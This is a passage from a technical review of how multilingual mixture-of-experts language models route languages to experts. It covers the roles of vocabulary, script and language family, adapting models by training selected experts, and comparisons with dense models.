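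The paper's main examples don't establish whether shared tokens explain similar routing. Hindi and Marathi share about 90 percent of their tokens and have similar routing, but they are also related and both use Devanagari. English and Dutch are related, share only about 9 percent of their tokens and differ in routing, but English routing also differs from that of most other languages in this model.

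"Vocabulary overlap" may also largely measure shared script here. After the further training, the model's perplexity per token was 1.97 for Hindi and 13.4 for English. Such a low value for Hindi would be expected if each Hindi token is only a letter or part of one, and any two languages written in Devanagari would then share most of their tokens.

Urdu is a better test because its grammar and everyday vocabulary are very close to Hindi's, but its script comes from Arabic, an unrelated language. In a separate experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained all the model's weights on 800 million tokens of one new language and measured the effect on the seven earlier ones. They used MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The table shows the earlier language whose score fell most in each case.

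| New language | Earlier language with the largest loss | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonian | Finnish | 96.3 | 86.1 |
| Marathi | Hindi | 99.1 | 91.7 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 96.0 | 89.5 |
| Ukrainian | Russian | 96.0 | 92.1 |
| Slovak | Czech | 94.0 | 90.5 |
| Catalan | Finnish | 96.3 | 93.1 |

Training on Urdu lowered the Arabic score by 6.5 points but left the Hindi score unchanged at about 99 percent. The Hindi score could have fallen, since training on Marathi lowered it by 7.4 points. In this case, the interference followed script and vocabulary rather than ancestry. Training changed every weight, including the tables that convert tokens to vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the interference occurred in the experts.

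In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that related languages activate similar experts in their models, while languages without close relatives use more specialised ones. That fits both explanations, since related languages usually share words and letters. The vocabulary explanation applies mainly to the last layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found that in the middle layers, standard Arabic and Arabic in Latin letters have similar routing despite sharing few tokens.

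### Training the experts a language uses

If some experts near the output serve particular languages, training only those should be an efficient way to add a related language. Khandelwal and colleagues tried this in the last two layers:

1. For each expert, calculate the share of each language's tokens that the router sends to it.
2. Subtract the second-highest share from the highest.
3. If the difference is more than 1 percentage point, assign the expert to the language with the highest share. This usually gives a language five to seven experts per layer.
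4. To add Estonian, for example, train the Finnish experts and the two layers' routers on about 300 million tokens of Estonian, and freeze everything else.

Another version also trains the five experts in each layer that are most used, on average, across the seven languages. Both versions change less than 2 percent of the model's parameters. The table gives the average MultiBLiMP score over six new languages.

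| Weights trained | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 76.9 |
| Random experts | 73.8 |
| Language-specific experts | 78.7 |
| 20 experts per layer, ranked by language preference | 77.7 |
| Language-specific and shared experts | 83.6 |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6 |
| All weights | 89.7 |

Training only the language-specific experts gave a gain of 1.8 points, compared with 12.8 for full training. Training the shared experts as well added another 4.9 points. This wasn't just because more weights were trainable, since the result for 20 experts per layer was weaker. Even near the output, then, much of what the model needs for a new language seems to be in experts that many languages use. The paper doesn't report results for training the shared experts alone, so it isn't clear how much the language-specific ones add.

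The rule for assigning experts is also loose. The average OLMoE expert processes 12.5 percent of tokens, so an expert that processes 13 percent of Spanish tokens and 11.9 percent of Czech tokens counts as a Spanish expert. When the researchers raised the threshold to 2 percentage points, no expert qualified for Hindi.

After the longer training on 800 million tokens, the version with shared experts lost no more than 2 points in any earlier language in five of six cases. The exception was training on Marathi, which lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 71.1 percent in Russian and from 94.0 to 74.4 percent in Czech, but by only 1.9 points in Hindi. Why this happened only with Marathi is unclear. Still, changing a small set of experts for one language can evidently damage unrelated languages, so these experts are not functionally independent.

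### Adding Hebrew and Japanese

Bar Joseph and colleagues found that further training can make two languages use more similar experts. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano further on a mix of about 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English, then recounted the shared experts using their specificity index. They also examined an existing version of Qwen3 that had been trained further on Japanese.

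| Model | Further training | Shared before (%) | Shared after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | Hebrew and English text | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Nemotron | Hebrew and English text | 73.4 | 99.2 |
| Nemotron | Hebrew and English examples of tasks | 73.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 | Japanese text | 52.3 | 66.4 |

These percentages have the same weakness as the earlier counts, because the index averages unrelated experts from different layers. The cosine similarity between the two languages' expert use is more reliable, since the researchers calculated it separately for each layer. Its average over Nemotron's layers rose from 0.818 to 0.957 after further training on text, and to 0.926 after training on examples of tasks. In Qwen3 it also rose, from 0.724.

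Even this measure rises when both languages simply use their experts more evenly. Here is an invented layer with four experts:

| | Hebrew use | English use | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.31 | −0.33 |
| After | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.86 | −0.33 |

Each language still prefers its own expert after training, but more even use of the experts almost triples the cosine similarity and lowers the first expert's specificity index from 0.75 to 0.33. The correlation doesn't change, because it compares only deviations from even use. Further training did make Hebrew's expert use more even, which may explain some of the apparent convergence.

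The load-balancing penalty probably contributed to the change in routing. When Bar Joseph and colleagues switched it off in a trial, routing stayed closer to its original pattern. The penalty may also explain a reversal in Qwen3, where Hebrew came to use a wider range of experts than English in most layers. Hebrew now made up most of the training text, so the penalty pushed Hebrew tokens toward more experts, as it presumably had with English tokens originally.

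In the last layers, both original models sent Hebrew tokens to an unusually narrow set of experts. Further training on text reduced this narrowness in Qwen3 and largely removed it in Nemotron. Training on Japanese text also corrected most of it in Qwen3. Another version of Qwen3, further trained only on Japanese examples of tasks, kept the original's narrow routing in those layers. The researchers suggest that text is better than examples for correcting this. But examples were enough in Nemotron, and the two Japanese versions of Qwen3 came from different teams that used different data.

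It is also unclear whether broader routing makes a model better. Average scores on six Hebrew tests rose from 61.9 to 62.7 in Qwen3 and from 65.6 to 68.0 in Nemotron. Almost all of Nemotron's net gain came from a quiz about Israel, on which its score rose from 58.1 to 72.1. Qwen3's score on the same quiz fell from 61.0 to 58.1. A model could learn facts about Israel from Hebrew text regardless of which experts process it. Training on the same text with frozen routers would help show how much the routing matters.

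These results seem to conflict with those for OLMoE, where languages came to differ more in the last layers, but Bar Joseph and colleagues compared other languages only with English. Of the 21 pairs among OLMoE's seven training languages, 15 don't include English, and the non-English languages originally used much the same experts. Further training could therefore bring each language closer to English while separating non-English languages, such as Finnish and Hindi, from each other. Consistent with this, Khandelwal and colleagues report that English stood out somewhat less after training.

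### Experts for language families

Developers can also impose a separation. In *Efficiently Democratizing Medical LLMs for 50 Languages*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted a small dense model, Qwen2-0.5B, into an MoE model with one expert per layer for each of 12 languages. They trained it on medical text with different routing rules and compared it with dense models. The table gives average accuracy on medical questions in those 12 languages and in 38 others with less training text.

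| Model | Parameters, active / total (billions) | 12 languages (%) | 38 other languages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 0.81 / 0.81 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| Dense | 3.95 / 3.95 | 42.0 | 30.9 |
| MoE, only the language's own expert and one common expert | 0.81 / 3.95 | 30.9 | 26.1 |
| MoE, router chooses freely | 0.81 / 3.95 | 39.7 | 29.9 |
| MoE, own expert always included, other chosen freely | 0.81 / 3.95 | 40.0 | 32.0 |

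The strictest separation gave the worst results in both groups of languages. Letting the router mix languages recovered most of the loss. Guaranteeing each language its own expert then improved results slightly for the 12 languages and by about 2 points for the others.

In the last version of the model, languages shared many experts in the early layers and relied more on their own in the late layers. The researchers had told the model which expert belonged to which language, so this division wasn't spontaneous. The pattern led them to a simpler design, with experts only in the last two layers and ordinary feed-forward blocks everywhere else. They covered 50 languages with seven experts, one per language family.

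This model, built on Qwen2-7B, scored 69.9 percent in the 12 main languages and 58.3 percent in the others, compared with 68.5 and 56.3 percent for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. The small advantage doesn't show that family is the right way to group languages. Some of the groups are wrong (Guarani is with the Indo-European languages, and Hausa is with Swahili), and Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that grouping by vocabulary might have worked better. Comparing the model with one that groups languages at random would show whether the choice of grouping matters.

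*Group then Scale* (2025) groups languages by fine-tuning a model on each one and comparing how its parameters change. The resulting MoE model did better than a dense model given further training, but it also had more parameters.

### Are dense models less separated?

Bandarkar and colleagues write that MoE models rely on language-agnostic parameters in the middle layers just as dense models do, "if anything, in a clearer, more modular way". Martin and colleagues cite that paper for their claim that the separation is most visible in MoE models. But the paper examined only MoE models, so it is better evidence of how visible the separation is than of how strong it is.

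Dense models can have strong separation too. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examined three families of dense models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, it found a group of neurons that matters for Chinese and barely overlaps with the groups for other kinds of text. It attributes such separation to differences between the tokens in the training data, not to the size of the model, and suggests that languages that share many tokens with English may be less separate. Vocabulary seems to have a similar effect on routing in the last layers of OLMoE, so this dependence is probably not unique to mixture-of-experts models.

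The closest thing to a matched comparison of MoE and dense models measures performance. Adding languages to a model of fixed size usually makes it worse at the ones it already has, which is called the *curse of multilinguality*. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that going from 12 to 200 languages raised loss 83 percent less in an MoE model with 32 experts than in a dense model. If the dense model's loss rose by 0.10, the MoE model's would rise by 0.017. Jiang and colleagues likewise report adding languages to their MoE models without the interference typical of dense ones.

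This suggests that languages compete less in an MoE model, but not necessarily because each has its own experts. An MoE model also has more parameters in total than a dense model that does the same amount of computation, so languages could compete less even if they used all the experts equally. Measuring routing in the same models as the number of languages grows would help distinguish these explanations.

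Routing can also overstate the separation. Developers often make an MoE model by *upcycling*, or building the experts from the weights of a trained dense model. Experts that start as copies of the same block may stay similar. If the router sends Bengali to one copy and English to another, the routing looks completely separate even if the two experts do nearly the same thing.

A fair comparison would train an MoE model and two dense models on the same text, with one dense model matching the MoE model's active parameter count and the other matching its total. It would then remove the same number of the weights that matter most for Bengali from each model and measure the damage to Bengali and to other languages. The neuron measure of Tang and colleagues would need to be adapted, because it requires a neuron to be active on roughly half of a language's tokens, and the average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B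 processes only 6.25 percent of them.

### Model size and number of experts

Most of the evidence on language routing comes from models with around 30 billion parameters or fewer, and no published study appears to have measured how the largest MoE models divide languages among their experts. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters, but measured accuracy instead of routing. They fine-tuned seven models on Belebele questions in Arabic dialects and tested them on three related languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French).

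OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an MoE model, improved from 45.3 to 78.8 percent on average. It gained 44 points in Hebrew and 22 in Amharic, but also 33 in French. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained only 2.3 points and the dense Qwen3-32B only 1.0, because both already did well. The researchers conclude that the training mainly taught the answer format. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether related languages use the same parameters. They also can't show an effect of architecture, since the MoE and dense models come from different developers and the two MoE models responded so differently.

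The number of experts matters as well as the size of the model. Phi-3.5-MoE has only 16 experts per layer. Zheng, Huang and colleagues raised its Bengali score from 36.0 to 46.9 by training experts selected partly for specificity, and to 49.5 by training the experts used most for Bengali. They suggest that when experts are few and large, the most-used and most specific ones are largely the same. A count of language-specific experts therefore depends partly on how finely the developers divided the model, so comparing counts between models can be misleading even when the languages and threshold are the same.
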